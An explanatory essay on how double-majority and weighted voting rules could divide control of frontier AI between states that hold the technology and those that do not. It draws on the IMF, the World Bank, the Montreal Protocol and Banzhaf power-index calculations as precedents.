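# Double-majority and weighted voting rules for sharing control of frontier AI between technology holders and non-holders

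## How a voting rule shares out control

The voting rules of an international organisation determine which states can adopt a joint decision and which can block one. They cause the most trouble where some members contribute money or goods and others contribute mainly their numbers, as in development banks and commodity agreements. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raises the same problem. Only a few developers can train these systems. Training and running them takes compute, the computing capacity of specialised chips in large data centres, and both the developers and the compute are in a small number of states. A holder is a state that has the restricted technology on its territory or under its control, and all other states are non-holders.

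A frontier AI system trained in one country could help someone attack computer networks in another, and an accident with a very capable system could harm people whose governments had no part in building it. Non-holders therefore have a reason to want a say, but holders may refuse any arrangement that would let others direct an industry they paid for. If the two groups set up a joint body anyway, it needs a rule for settling disagreements between them. As of October 2026, no international body with binding votes over frontier AI appears to exist, so the evidence on how such rules work comes from other fields.

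### The parts of a rule

Any voting rule specifies who votes, how much each vote weighs, what share of the votes a proposal needs (the threshold), whether the votes go into one count or several, and what happens if no proposal passes (the default outcome).

The voters are usually governments, but not always. Gavi, a public-private partnership that widens access to vaccines, gives five seats to developing countries, five to donor countries, and one each to civil society, the vaccine industry and research institutes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The overview is a self-described rough note that took about 20 hours and draws partly on conversations with language models, so it is more useful for comparing organisations broadly than as an authority on any one of them.

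People tend to overlook the default outcome, which is what happens when a vote fails, but for frontier AI it may matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a body needs 60 percent of the votes to act. If developers need its approval before a large training run, any group with more than 40 percent of the votes can block the run. If the run may go ahead unless the body votes to stop it, the same group can make sure it is allowed. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, automatically adopt the final decision in a trade dispute unless there is a consensus against it, so a losing state cannot block the ruling alone, as it could if adoption needed everyone's agreement.

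Five rules recur in practice. Forethought gives the first four examples below, and *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) gives the last.

| Rule | What a proposal needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The agreement of every member | NATO, for its normal decisions |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes, one per member | The International Atomic Energy Agency, for ordinary matters |
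| Supermajority | A higher fixed share, such as two-thirds | The World Health Organization, to appoint its Director-General |
| Weighted voting | A set share of votes that members hold in unequal numbers | The World Bank's main lending arm, where votes mostly follow shares of capital |
| Double majority | Two majorities, counted separately, in the same vote | The Global Environment Facility, with 60 percent of countries and 60 percent of contributions |

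These rules can overlap, because weighted voting fixes only how many votes each member casts, and a weighted body still has to choose a threshold. A double majority can require majorities in two separate groups or count the same members in two ways. O'Neill and Peleg note that in some commodity organisations, exporters and importers each hold half of the votes, and a motion may need a majority within both groups. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, counts the same countries first by number and then by how much money they contribute.

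O'Neill and Peleg trace this second form to a dispute in seventeenth-century Kremsier, Moravia. The Jewish community there was electing a shamash, a synagogue attendant, and by custom the winner needed a majority of both the members and the money. Forty of the 45 members backed one candidate. The five opponents were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60 percent of the tithes, so neither side could win without the other. The forty asked Rabbi Menahem Mendel Krochmal to strike the rule down as unfair. He upheld it, partly on the grounds that those who would pay more for the attendant deserved a greater say. He then recalculated who had paid what, included a fund to which everyone contributed per head, and found that the popular candidate also had a majority of the money. A double majority protects both groups, but the result can depend on how the second majority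 is measured.

### Why a share of votes is not a share of control

The Mathematics Democracy Institute describes a parliament with three parties, where A and B have 49 votes each, C has 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two parties can pass a proposal and no party can pass one alone, so C has the same power as the others with 2 percent of the votes.

The Banzhaf index, which takes its name from the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts a number on this. Call a set of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal a winning coalition, and call a member critical to it if the coalition would lose without that member. LibreTexts' *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* gives the procedure: list all the winning coalitions, mark the critical members in each, count how often each member is critical, and divide by the total for all members. If *c*ᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which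 member *i* is critical, the index of member *i* in a body of *n* members is

*B*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The three-member body has four winning coalitions. Both members are critical in each two-member coalition (A with B, A with C, and B with C). No member is critical in the coalition of all three, because the other two would still win. Each member is therefore critical twice, out of six times in total, and has an index of 2/6, or one third.

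The result depends heavily on the threshold. With the same weights and other thresholds, the same arithmetic gives:

| Threshold, out of 100 votes | What passes a proposal | Who has a veto | Index of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Any two members | Nobody | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 52 to 98 | A and B, with or without C | A and B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 99 or 100 | All three members | Everybody | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

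Raising the threshold by one vote, from 51 to 52, takes C from equal power with the other two members to none. The first and last rows have the same index, although any two members can pass a decision at 51 and all three must agree at 99. The index compares members with each other, so it is little guide to how easily the body as a whole can act. Simple addition shows who can block a decision. A member has a veto if the votes of all the other members together fall short of the threshold, and a group is a blocking minority if the votes outside it fall short.

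The weights and threshold in a voting rule can give a member a veto without a special clause in the charter. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, a substantive resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent ones. O'Neill and Peleg point out that this is equivalent to a weighted rule with seven votes for each permanent member, one for each of the other ten, and a threshold of 39 out of 45. If one permanent member withholds its votes, the other fourteen members have only 38, so the resolution fails.

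Some members of real voting bodies have had votes but no power. Another edition of *Calculating Power Banzhaf Power Index* analyzes a county board in New York on which six districts had votes. Hempstead's two districts and Oyster Bay each had a Banzhaf index of one third. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove each had an index of zero, because any two of the three larger districts could win on their own and no coalition could win without at least two of them.

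Attempts to help small members can backfire for the same reason. Many weighted bodies give every member an equal number of basic votes and distribute the rest by size or contribution. O'Neill and Peleg construct a five-member case in which basic votes hurt the smallest member. Without them, the members hold 12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes out of 100, and a proposal needs 51. The smallest member can complete a majority with the largest (12 and 40 make 52) or with the three middle members. If the members share a quarter of the votes equally, the holdings become 14, 17, 17, 17 and 35. The smallest member gains two votes, but it and the largest now have only 49 together, and the three middle members reach 51 without it. By the formula above, its index falls from 2/22, about 9 percent, to zero. O'Neill and Peleg add that this is unlikely in large bodies, which have so many possible coalitions that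 a small member can nearly always decide the outcome in some of them. However, a body made up of a few frontier AI states and their partners might not be large enough for this to hold.

The Banzhaf index makes the strong assumption that all coalitions are equally likely, as if each member voted independently by tossing a fair coin. Under that assumption, A and B disagree half of the time, and C, who matters only when they disagree, decides half of all votes. Real members have interests and allies. If A and B agree nine times in ten, C decides only one vote in ten, although the rule and the index have not changed. So if A and B were rival holders, a small non-holder in C's place could have a lot of influence. If they shared an interest in keeping their technology to themselves, C's equality would give it little influence on the questions it cares about most. The index describes a rule fairly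 before anyone knows what the members want, but it should not serve as a forecast of who will win.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the voting threshold, to unanimity if necessary, protects members from being outvoted but makes agreement harder. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes this as a trade-off between exploitation costs and decision costs. Exploitation costs are what members lose when others outvote them, and they fall as the threshold rises because fewer states can end up on the losing side. Decision costs are what it takes to get enough members to agree, including the good decisions that are never made, and they rise with the threshold because more states must agree.

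An example with three states, each with one vote, illustrates the two costs. If a proposal gives two states a gain of 1 each and the third a loss of 5, a simple majority passes it, although it leaves the group worse off by 3. Unanimity stops it. If another proposal gives two states a gain of 5 each and the third a loss of 1, the group would be better off by 9, but under unanimity the third state will refuse unless the others compensate it. It can also demand far more than its loss, since the others would rather give up most of their 10 than lose all of it. A state that stands to gain can hold out in the same way. The notes in an online forum's copy of the Forethought overview, *Lit review of some international organisations*, quote passages in which Posner and Sykes discuss this.

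In economics, the argument goes back to Buchanan and Tullock, who linked the expected cost of reaching a decision to the proportion of the group that must agree in their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*. They thought earlier writers had largely neglected this cost and so missed the only rational economic case for accepting less than unanimity.

Reaching a decision need not get harder at an even rate as the threshold rises. If 100 members each favour a proposal with a probability of 60 percent, independently of one another, it passes about 97 times in 100 with a threshold of 51 votes, about 9 times in 100 with 67, and about once in 1,000 with 75. Real governments do not decide independently, so the exact figures mean little, but raising the threshold over a fairly narrow range can turn a body that usually acts into one that almost never does.

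Posner and Sykes also expect groups of similar states to accept lower thresholds, since such states have less to fear from one another. Holders and non-holders of frontier AI are about as dissimilar as members can be on this subject, which suggests that a joint body would start with high thresholds and the deadlock they bring. The difficulty of enforcement also favors high thresholds. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) model a body in which no outside authority can make a country follow a decision it voted against. They find that unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. The model seems to fit frontier AI well, because a holder that loses a vote keeps its chips and so can ignore the result.

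None of this makes unanimity the right choice for AI. If training continues by default, a rule under which nothing passes leaves the holders free to do as they like and the non-holders with the risk. Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory in some way. They prefer quadratic voting, in which the total price of a member's votes rises with the square of the number it buys, so that states can show how much they care about an issue. They concede that it may be too unusual for early use.

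### How common the main rules are

The broadest count of the voting rules states have chosen comes from the political scientists Blake and Payton, who in 2015 published data on 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. Forethought rounds their figures to about 45 percent majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting. For each organisation, Blake and Payton recorded only the rule its highest body used at its founding for regular substantive decisions. An organisation that decides most things by majority but its budget by two-thirds is therefore counted only under majority. The data have no separate category for double majorities, so they cannot show how common these are.

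Security organisations and those with few members tend towards unanimity, while development banks and commodity organisations tend towards weighted voting. Blake and Payton's explanation for the weighted voting is that such bodies cannot work without certain members, who can ask for extra votes as a condition of joining. In their statistical model, being a bank or fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and dealing with international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 points. A body for frontier AI would deal with security and would be nearly useless without the few states that have the technology, so past practice could support either a veto for every member or extra votes for the holders.

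International bodies commonly seek consensus and vote only as a last resort, whatever their formal voting rule. Members still know how a vote would probably end, and they bargain accordingly.

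## Votes weighted by economic size and capital: the IMF and the World Bank

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Its 191 members leave most decisions to an Executive Board of 25 directors, each representing either one large country or a group of countries. The board usually works by consensus and keeps voting to a minimum, according to *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the two institutions. Each director's votes depend mostly on money. The World Bank, which lends for development and was created at the same 1944 Bretton Woods conference as the IMF, has a similar system.

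### From an economy to a quota

Each IMF member pays a subscription equal to its quota. The IMF expresses quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset whose value follows a basket of major currencies. In its *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, the IMF (2026) lists four uses of the quota: it sets what a member must contribute, determines most of its votes, guides how much it can borrow, and sets its share when the IMF issues new SDRs to all members.

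Quotas start from a formula that the members agreed in 2008:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term in the brackets is the member's share of the total for all members. The IMF raises the weighted sum to the power of 0.95 and then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

- GDP is a three-year average of two measures. A table of quotas from the IMF (2010) gives the blend as 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices and so makes most poorer economies look larger.
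- Openness is the sum of a country's current payments and receipts (trade in goods and services, income and transfers), averaged over five years. It counts gross flows, so a component that crosses a border three times on its way into a car counts three times. This helps small trading economies.
- Variability measures how far a country's current receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend. It stands in for the chance that the country will need to borrow.
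- Reserves are the country's official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, and reflect its ability to lend.

A country with 10 percent of the world's GDP, 6 percent of openness, 6 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves would have a weighted sum of 5 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 1, or 8.7 percent. The exponent, which the IMF calls a compression factor, then shifts a little of the total quota from large members to small ones. If one member's weighted sum is 1,000 times another's, its calculated quota is only about 700 times as large.

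The four terms favor different members: GDP and reserves give more weight to those able to pay, while variability gives more weight to those likely to need help. Members that never expect to borrow and members that expect to borrow often can therefore each have a part of the formula to defend, which may help explain why it is so hard to change.

The result is only a guide, because members negotiate the actual quotas. They can spread an increase in proportion to existing quotas, in proportion to calculated ones, or by some mixture with special allowances. A paper for the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018) discussed "dilution limits", which would cap the loss for members whose share was due to fall.

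### From a quota to a share of the votes

The IMF's charter, the Articles of Agreement, gives each member one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes. Basic votes together make up 5.502 percent of all votes (current text, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act*, 1985).

*IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) puts the quota of Ethiopia, a small member, at SDR 300.7 million and the total of all quotas at about SDR 476.4 billion. Ethiopia's quota gives it 3,007 votes, and all quotas together give about 4.764 million. Quota-based votes are 94.498 percent of all votes, so there are about 5.04 million votes in total, of which about 277,000 are basic votes. Dividing the basic votes equally among 191 members gives each one 1,452. The United States' share can be calculated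 the same way from its quota of SDR 82,994.2 million.

| | United States | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Quota, in millions of SDRs | 82,994.2 | 300.7 |
| Votes from the quota | 829,942 | 3,007 |
| Basic votes | 1,452 | 1,452 |
| All votes | 831,394 | 4,459 |
| Share of quotas | 17.42 percent | 0.06 percent |
| Share of votes | 16.49 percent | 0.09 percent |

Basic votes make up about a third of Ethiopia's votes and less than 0.2 percent of the United States' votes. They reduce the gap between the two countries from 276 to 1 in quotas to 186 to 1 in votes, but Ethiopia still has little power in the IMF.

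The IMF's original Articles gave each member 250 basic votes, which together made up about 11 percent of all votes. The number stayed at 250 while quotas grew many times over, and by the 2000s basic votes had fallen to about 2 percent of the total. The 2008 reform raised them and, according to the IMF board's report on it, fixed them as a constant share of all votes. If a body grants basic votes as a fixed number instead of a fixed percentage, their share shrinks each time it increases the other votes.

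### What each threshold controls

By default, the IMF decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. Its Articles require 70 or 85 percent for particular subjects, which the IMF (2016) lists in an appendix to its financial operations guide.

| Majority | Share needed to block | Decisions it governs |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Half of the votes cast | Loans to members, and everything for which the Articles set no other majority |
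| 70 percent of all votes | More than 30 percent | Interest charges on loans, the interest rate on SDRs, suspension of a member's voting rights |
| 85 percent of all votes | More than 15 percent | Changes in quotas, new SDRs, sales of gold, expulsion of a member, amendments to the Articles |

The United States can veto any decision that requires 85 percent of the votes, because it holds 16.49 percent and the other members together hold only 83.51 percent. No other member can block such a decision alone, as the next largest, Japan, has only about 6 percent. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 40 percent of the world's people but a little over 14 percent of the votes, just short of the more than 15 percent needed to block one.

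The 85 percent rule gives the United States a veto over the framework of the IMF, which includes its distribution of votes, its size and its charter. The Bretton Woods Project overstates the veto when it describes the rule as covering all "substantive issues". A loan to a country in crisis is substantive, but it needs only a simple majority, so the United States cannot block it alone. Nor can it alone block decisions that require 70 percent, for which it needs allies with about another 13.5 percent of the votes.

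When a decision requires a special majority, a member's absence also has the same effect as a vote against. A simple majority is a share of the votes cast, so absent members aren't counted, but the 70 and 85 percent thresholds are shares of total voting power. A government can therefore abstain on a quota increase with the same effect as voting against it, without openly opposing it.

A member with a veto can block a proposal before it reaches a vote. In 2020, the United States opposed a new issue of SDRs during the pandemic, and none took place that year. A new administration supported one, and in 2021 the members approved an issue worth about $650 billion.

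A change in quotas originally needed four-fifths of the votes, according to the Articles as printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large. The United States could block a change because it held $2.75 billion of the $8.8 billion in quotas, or 31 percent, as listed in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944). Its current share of 16.49 percent would be too small for a veto under the old rule, but it kept its veto because the members later raised the threshold to 85 percent.

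### Amendments also count members

An amendment to the IMF's Articles takes effect only when three-fifths of the members, having 85 percent of the votes, accept it. The IMF otherwise weights votes by money, but it requires this double majority for its most serious decisions. With 191 members, an amendment needs 115 acceptances, so any 77 members can block it by refusing. Seventy-seven members the size of Ethiopia would have less than 7 percent of the votes, too few to block a quota increase or a sale of gold.

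The requirement for acceptance by three-fifths of members has probably made a practical difference at least once. According to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* (2025), three-fifths meant 113 members at the time of the reforms agreed in 2008. An amendment on members' voice and participation had 117 acceptances when it took effect, while one on the IMF's power to invest had exactly 113. The investment amendment seems to have been held up until one more country, however small, accepted it, after the members with most of the votes had agreed.

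Expelling a member similarly requires a majority of the governors, one from each country, and that majority must hold 85 percent of the votes. Every member must accept a change to any of three provisions: the right to leave the IMF, the rule that nobody can change a member's quota without its consent, and the rule that only the member itself can propose a new official exchange value for its currency.

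The system is not fully consistent. The Articles set no special majority for closing the IMF, so on a plain reading the governors could dissolve it by a simple majority of votes cast, although they would need 85 percent to sell its gold.

### Voting power and voting share

In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* (2002), University of Warwick economist Dennis Leech computed every member's Banzhaf index from the IMF's 1999 vote allocations. The United States then had about 17 percent of the votes. Leech found that its power over simple-majority decisions was considerably greater than that share, while special majorities limited its power.

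A rough calculation with current voting shares gives the same pattern. If all the other members voted by tossing a coin, the United States would decide the outcome of about three in four votes under a simple majority. Its Banzhaf index would be about 24 percent, against 16.49 percent of the votes, and the index of most other members would be roughly a tenth lower than their share. The remaining votes are spread over 190 members and many cancel out, so the margin between the two sides is usually smaller than 16 percentage points and the United States decides the result.

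The United States' advantage shrinks when a decision requires 85 percent of the votes. It belongs to every winning coalition, but so does almost every other sizable member, because a proposal fails if it loses more than 15 percent. Leech concluded that this threshold severely reduces the IMF's ability to act and leaves the United States with little more than a veto. The country therefore has the most power to get proposals passed under the rule that gives it no veto. A holder of frontier AI negotiating a voting rule would have to decide whether it cared more about passing its own proposals or blocking those of others, since a high threshold would make it easier for every member to block proposals.

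On the Executive Board, however, many members share a director, who must cast all their votes together. Canada's director also represents Ireland and several Caribbean states. Canada has more than half of the group's votes, so the others could never outvote it if the group settled its position by weighted vote. The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada) together have about 41 percent of the Board's votes. When they agree, they can block any decision that requires a 70 or 85 percent majority, and they need only about another 9 percent to pass a loan.

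### The World Bank's main lending arm

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the part of the World Bank that lends to middle-income countries and creditworthy poorer ones, bases votes on shares in its capital, where the IMF uses quotas. Under the original terms in the U.S. Congress' *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*, its capital was $10 billion, divided into 100,000 shares of $100,000 each that only member governments could buy. Each member has one vote per share, plus an equal number of basic votes. Basic votes now make up 5.55 percent of the total, or about 0.03 percent for each country.

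A simple majority of the votes cast decides ordinary matters, including loans. Amending the IBRD's Articles requires three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes, as at the IMF, so the United States can block an amendment with its share of about 16 percent. The members raised the voting threshold from 80 percent in 1989. At both institutions, the threshold rose as the largest member's share declined.

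By contrast, the original terms require three-quarters of the votes for a capital increase, so a member with 16 percent cannot block one alone. It can decline to buy new shares, but its voting share will then fall as others buy theirs. The Articles protect it by giving each member the right to buy enough of any new issue to keep its existing proportion. If all members use that right, an increase raises the Bank's capital without shifting votes, so a realignment depends on some members agreeing to buy less than their entitlement.

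Since 2016 the Bank has also had a formula to guide such negotiations. It gives 80 percent of the weight to the size of a member's economy and 20 percent to its contributions to the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, so donors can earn a claim to votes in one part of the Bank by giving money to another. The governors agreed to review shareholdings every five years, so a review was due in 2025. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expected the distribution of votes at the Bank and the IMF to last until the end of the decade.

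### Why the weights lag behind the economy

The IMF regularly updates the data for its quota formula, and in September 2025 it published figures up to 2023 (IMF 2025), but new data do not change any member's quota. The formula would give China more than twice its actual share of about 6 percent. Raising China's share toward that level requires a general review of quotas, which must take place at least every five years, and then approval by 85 percent of the votes.

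A member's quota cannot be changed without its consent, but its share still falls when other countries' quotas rise, even if its own stays the same. No member has an individual right to prevent that. Members can protect their shares through the 85 percent vote required for quota changes, because countries that expect to lose can block a change if they hold more than 15 percent of the vote between them. The United States can do so alone, but it has a particular reason to be careful, because it would lose this veto if its share fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

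Agreement among governments may not be enough either. The last review that moved shares, concluded in December 2010, doubled total quotas and shifted about 6 percent of them towards emerging and developing countries. But it depended on an amendment that took effect only in January 2016, after the United States Congress approved the package. A five-year delay would be a bigger problem for a frontier AI body that weighted votes by compute, for example, because shares of compute can change much faster than shares of the world economy.

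The members avoided the question in the next two reviews. They finished the fifteenth without a quota increase, and in December 2023 their governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota under the sixteenth, which left quota shares unchanged. Sub-Saharan Africa also got a third seat on the Executive Board, as TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reported. The seat gave the region another voice in discussions but no additional votes.

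Even the equal increase has yet to take effect. It needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the quotas, and therefore of the United States, which has 17.42 percent. The board has extended the deadline for consent several times. Most recently, on 8 May 2026, it moved the deadline to 15 November 2026 and gave members more time to take up increases under the 2010 agreement, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas Under the Sixteenth* (2026).

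Work on redistributing shares has also slipped, and the IMF still has no new formula for calculating them. When the governors approved the increase in 2023, they asked the board for possible approaches to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025, as Context.ph reported. In April 2025 the ministers who guide the IMF asked instead for general principles by spring 2026, according to the IMF's *Chair’s Statement* (2025). The resulting *Diriyah Guiding Principles* commit members to shares that better reflect their positions in the world economy, and to gradual, widely acceptable reform with no "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

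Developing countries and their supporters disagree about how much this achieved. The *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026) of the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on finance, welcomed the principles as an important milestone. A speaker in the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026) thought they contained nothing new and risked reinforcing the existing distribution, since they call for gradual change while 134 countries had called for urgency. The principles do seem to suit the members with the most to lose, because limiting the change in any one review, with reviews up to five years apart, would spread a large correction over many years even if nobody used a veto.

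The same speaker reported that a few members want to hold back talks on the seventeenth review until the United States has ratified the sixteenth. The Articles set a maximum interval between reviews but do not make one review depend on another. If those members prevailed, the United States, which holds a veto, could delay the next redistribution by not ratifying the sixteenth review's increase, which leaves its own share unchanged.

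Nordquist and Christoph expect the seventeenth review, in 2028, to be the first real opportunity since 2010 to change the shares significantly. They predict that members will see the outcome as illegitimate if it changes neither the formula nor the distribution, especially if large countries such as India and China gain nothing. They see the main political obstacle as the reluctance of the United States and Japan to give China a much larger role. A better formula would not remove that obstacle, since the dispute is partly about which country gains.

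### Paying, borrowing and the right to decide

The main argument for weighted votes is that the IMF and the World Bank can lend only what their members provide. If the IMF gave each country one vote, 96 members would form a majority. If each of them had a quota the size of Ethiopia's, together they would have supplied about 6 percent of the total, but they could set the terms on which they borrowed the other 94 percent. The large contributors would probably expect this and pay in less or stay out, leaving less money for the borrowers.

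The Articles take this logic further in votes on whether to waive certain borrowing conditions or cut off a member that misuses the IMF's money. A member loses one vote for each SDR 400,000 it has drawn, and a member whose currency the IMF has lent out gains one vote at the same rate. This gives members whose money is at risk more influence over the decisions that put it at risk. The amount counted in either case is capped at the member's quota. A country with Ethiopia's quota that had drawn the full amount would lose 751 of its 4,459 votes.

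The article *Quotas define members' voting rights and access to IMF financing* compares the IMF to a credit union, a cooperative whose members pool money and borrow from the pool. The comparison explains the pooling well, but it is an awkward defence of weighted votes because credit unions normally give each member one vote, regardless of deposit size.

Critics argue that the formula measures the wrong things or weights its components badly. *Reimagining the IMF* argues that it favours high-income countries and so limits other countries' voice and their access to emergency support. A country's quota determines both. *The Governance* (2024), a study on the G-24's website, points to the diminished role of basic votes. The 2008 reform stopped that decline, but basic votes' share of the total is still only about half what it was in 1944.

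A rule that counts only capital and economic size also gives borrowers no votes for their stake in loan conditions or for the interest they pay. Borrowers must carry out the spending cuts or other reforms that the IMF attaches to its loans, while the United States and the other large lenders rarely expect to face such conditions. The interest borrowers pay helps to cover the IMF's running costs.

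Rich countries contribute money for reasons besides votes, which weakens the case for the existing weights. Some members also lend to the IMF through the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of standing credit lines, and get no votes for doing so. Their reasons include interest on the loans and a wish to contain financial crises. Contributors may need enough votes to stop borrowers from outvoting them, but this does not establish that they need as many as they have. Some reformers would therefore keep the weighted votes but also require a majority of countries for ordinary decisions, as the Articles already do for amendments.

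## Separate majorities of two groups: the Montreal Protocol and its Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that commits countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties include the countries whose companies developed and sold most of these chemicals, as well as many that had barely begun to use them. No party gets extra votes for its wealth or for what it pays. If the parties cannot agree on certain important decisions, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each of two groups. One group consists of the Article 5 parties, developing countries whose low use of the chemicals entitles them to later deadlines and to money from a common fund. The other group, mostly industrialised countries, pays for the fund.

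### Why developing countries wanted a fund and a say in it

At first the Protocol covered only a few chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, used to put out fires. By mid-1990 it had about 60 parties. When they met in London that June, Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), said they accounted for over 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). He added that about 100 UN members had not joined, and that two of them, evidently China and India, had more than a third of the world's people. If either had equipped its households with CFC refrigerators, it could have undone much of what the parties achieved.

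Developing countries had little reason to accept the cost of avoiding this. They had done little of the damage, and companies in rich countries owned many of the patents and most of the know-how for the substitutes. Consultants estimated that compliance would cost developing countries at least $1.8 billion over 10 to 18 years, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Second Meeting* (1990). A preliminary study put India's costs up to 2010 at $1.2 billion, or a tenth of that if it kept refilling existing equipment with CFCs. But countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, because the Protocol banned parties from importing CFCs from non-parties and, from 1993, from exporting CFCs to them.

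By early 1990 governments broadly agreed that developing countries needed financial help, but disagreed about who should control the money. At a meeting in May, one delegation proposed a mechanism inside the World Bank that would draw on the Bank's existing resources. Because the Bank's votes were weighted, this would have left the main contributors in control. UNEP's *Report Of The Second Session Of The Third Meeting* (1990) records that China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, wanted grants from a fund "under the control of the Parties". The Bank's representative weakened the first proposal by saying that the Bank could take responsibility only if it received additional money.

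The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London. It pays the agreed incremental costs of compliance, which are the extra costs to a developing country of meeting the controls. According to the Multilateral Fund, a committee with equal numbers of members from the two groups decides how to spend the money, and the World Bank is one of four main agencies that carry out the projects. The contributors therefore got the Bank's expertise without using its voting rule to decide spending.

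### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can tighten the Protocol in two ways. An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls, or the figure for how much each chemical damages ozone. An amendment can change anything in the treaty, including the list of chemicals and the voting rule for adjustments.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Existing controls | Any part of the treaty |
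| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with a majority of each group | Two-thirds of the parties voting |
| Who must comply | Every party to which the existing control applies | Only parties that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after official notice | After a set number of ratifications |

The secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. If the adjustment passes, a government that voted against it must still comply unless it leaves the treaty. Adjustments require a majority of each group, but amendments can do without that requirement because no government has to ratify them.

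In London the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, according to a treaty compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, but the amendment needed ratifications and took effect 17 months later, on 10 August 1992. The European Community noted in its 1991 decision approving the package that only the amendment needed approval, according to the text on EU Monitor.

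The parties used the faster procedure again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The London schedule required industrialised countries to stop using the main CFCs and halons by 2000, apart from essential uses of halons. The new adjustments moved the date to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons, with exceptions for essential uses. They bound every party from September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). However, if an amendment added a chemical to the treaty, later adjustments to that chemical's schedule bind only the parties that ratified the amendment.

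An agreement on frontier AI might need a similar procedure. A limit on training compute could be out of date before enough states had ratified a new one, and states that refused to ratify could keep the old limit. But a holder would be giving a majority the power to tighten controls on its own industry, so it would probably care more about the voting rule for adjustments than about any other clause.

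### From shares of consumption to two groups

The 1987 text already had a kind of double majority. If the parties could not reach consensus on an adjustment, the adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least 50 percent of all the parties' consumption (production plus imports minus exports) of the controlled chemicals. The consumption test gave the most weight to the countries doing the most damage to the ozone layer.

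One decision had a higher threshold. According to the copy on EUR-Lex, the 1987 text included a future 50 percent cut in CFCs that would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore protect the cut even if every other party opposed it.

Governments began to rewrite the ordinary rule for adjustments in early 1990. In March a legal drafting group offered two alternatives, recorded in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. One kept the consumption test and added a requirement for two-thirds of the Article 5 parties. The other deleted the consumption test. On 23 May, UNEP's *Remaining Issues to Be Addressed at the Fourth Meeting* (1990) still listed the paragraph for attention. On 29 June the parties adopted a text that differed from both alternatives,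 reproduced in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990). It removed the consumption test and required separate majorities of the Article 5 parties voting and the other parties voting, in addition to two-thirds overall. The parties therefore seem to have settled on the final rule in the five weeks before adoption.

The attendance list from London gives an idea of what each version would have meant. It names 54 parties, one of which was the European Economic Community, which could vote only in place of its 12 member states. That leaves 53 votes, of which about 22 belonged to developing countries. If everyone voted and all 22 counted as Article 5 parties, the smallest groups that could have blocked an adjustment are:

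| Rule | Developing countries needed to block | Other countries needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 text | 18 | 18, or fewer with over half of consumption |
| First draft alternative | 8 | 18, or fewer with over half of consumption |
| Second draft alternative | 18 | 18 |
| Final text | 11 | 16 |

The final text made it much easier for developing countries to block an adjustment than the 1987 text had, though harder than the first alternative would have. Industrialised countries as a group kept the power to block. Under the 1987 rule, a few of the largest users of the chemicals could have defeated a proposal if they together accounted for more than half of consumption. After the change, they needed the votes of about half the governments in their group to block one.

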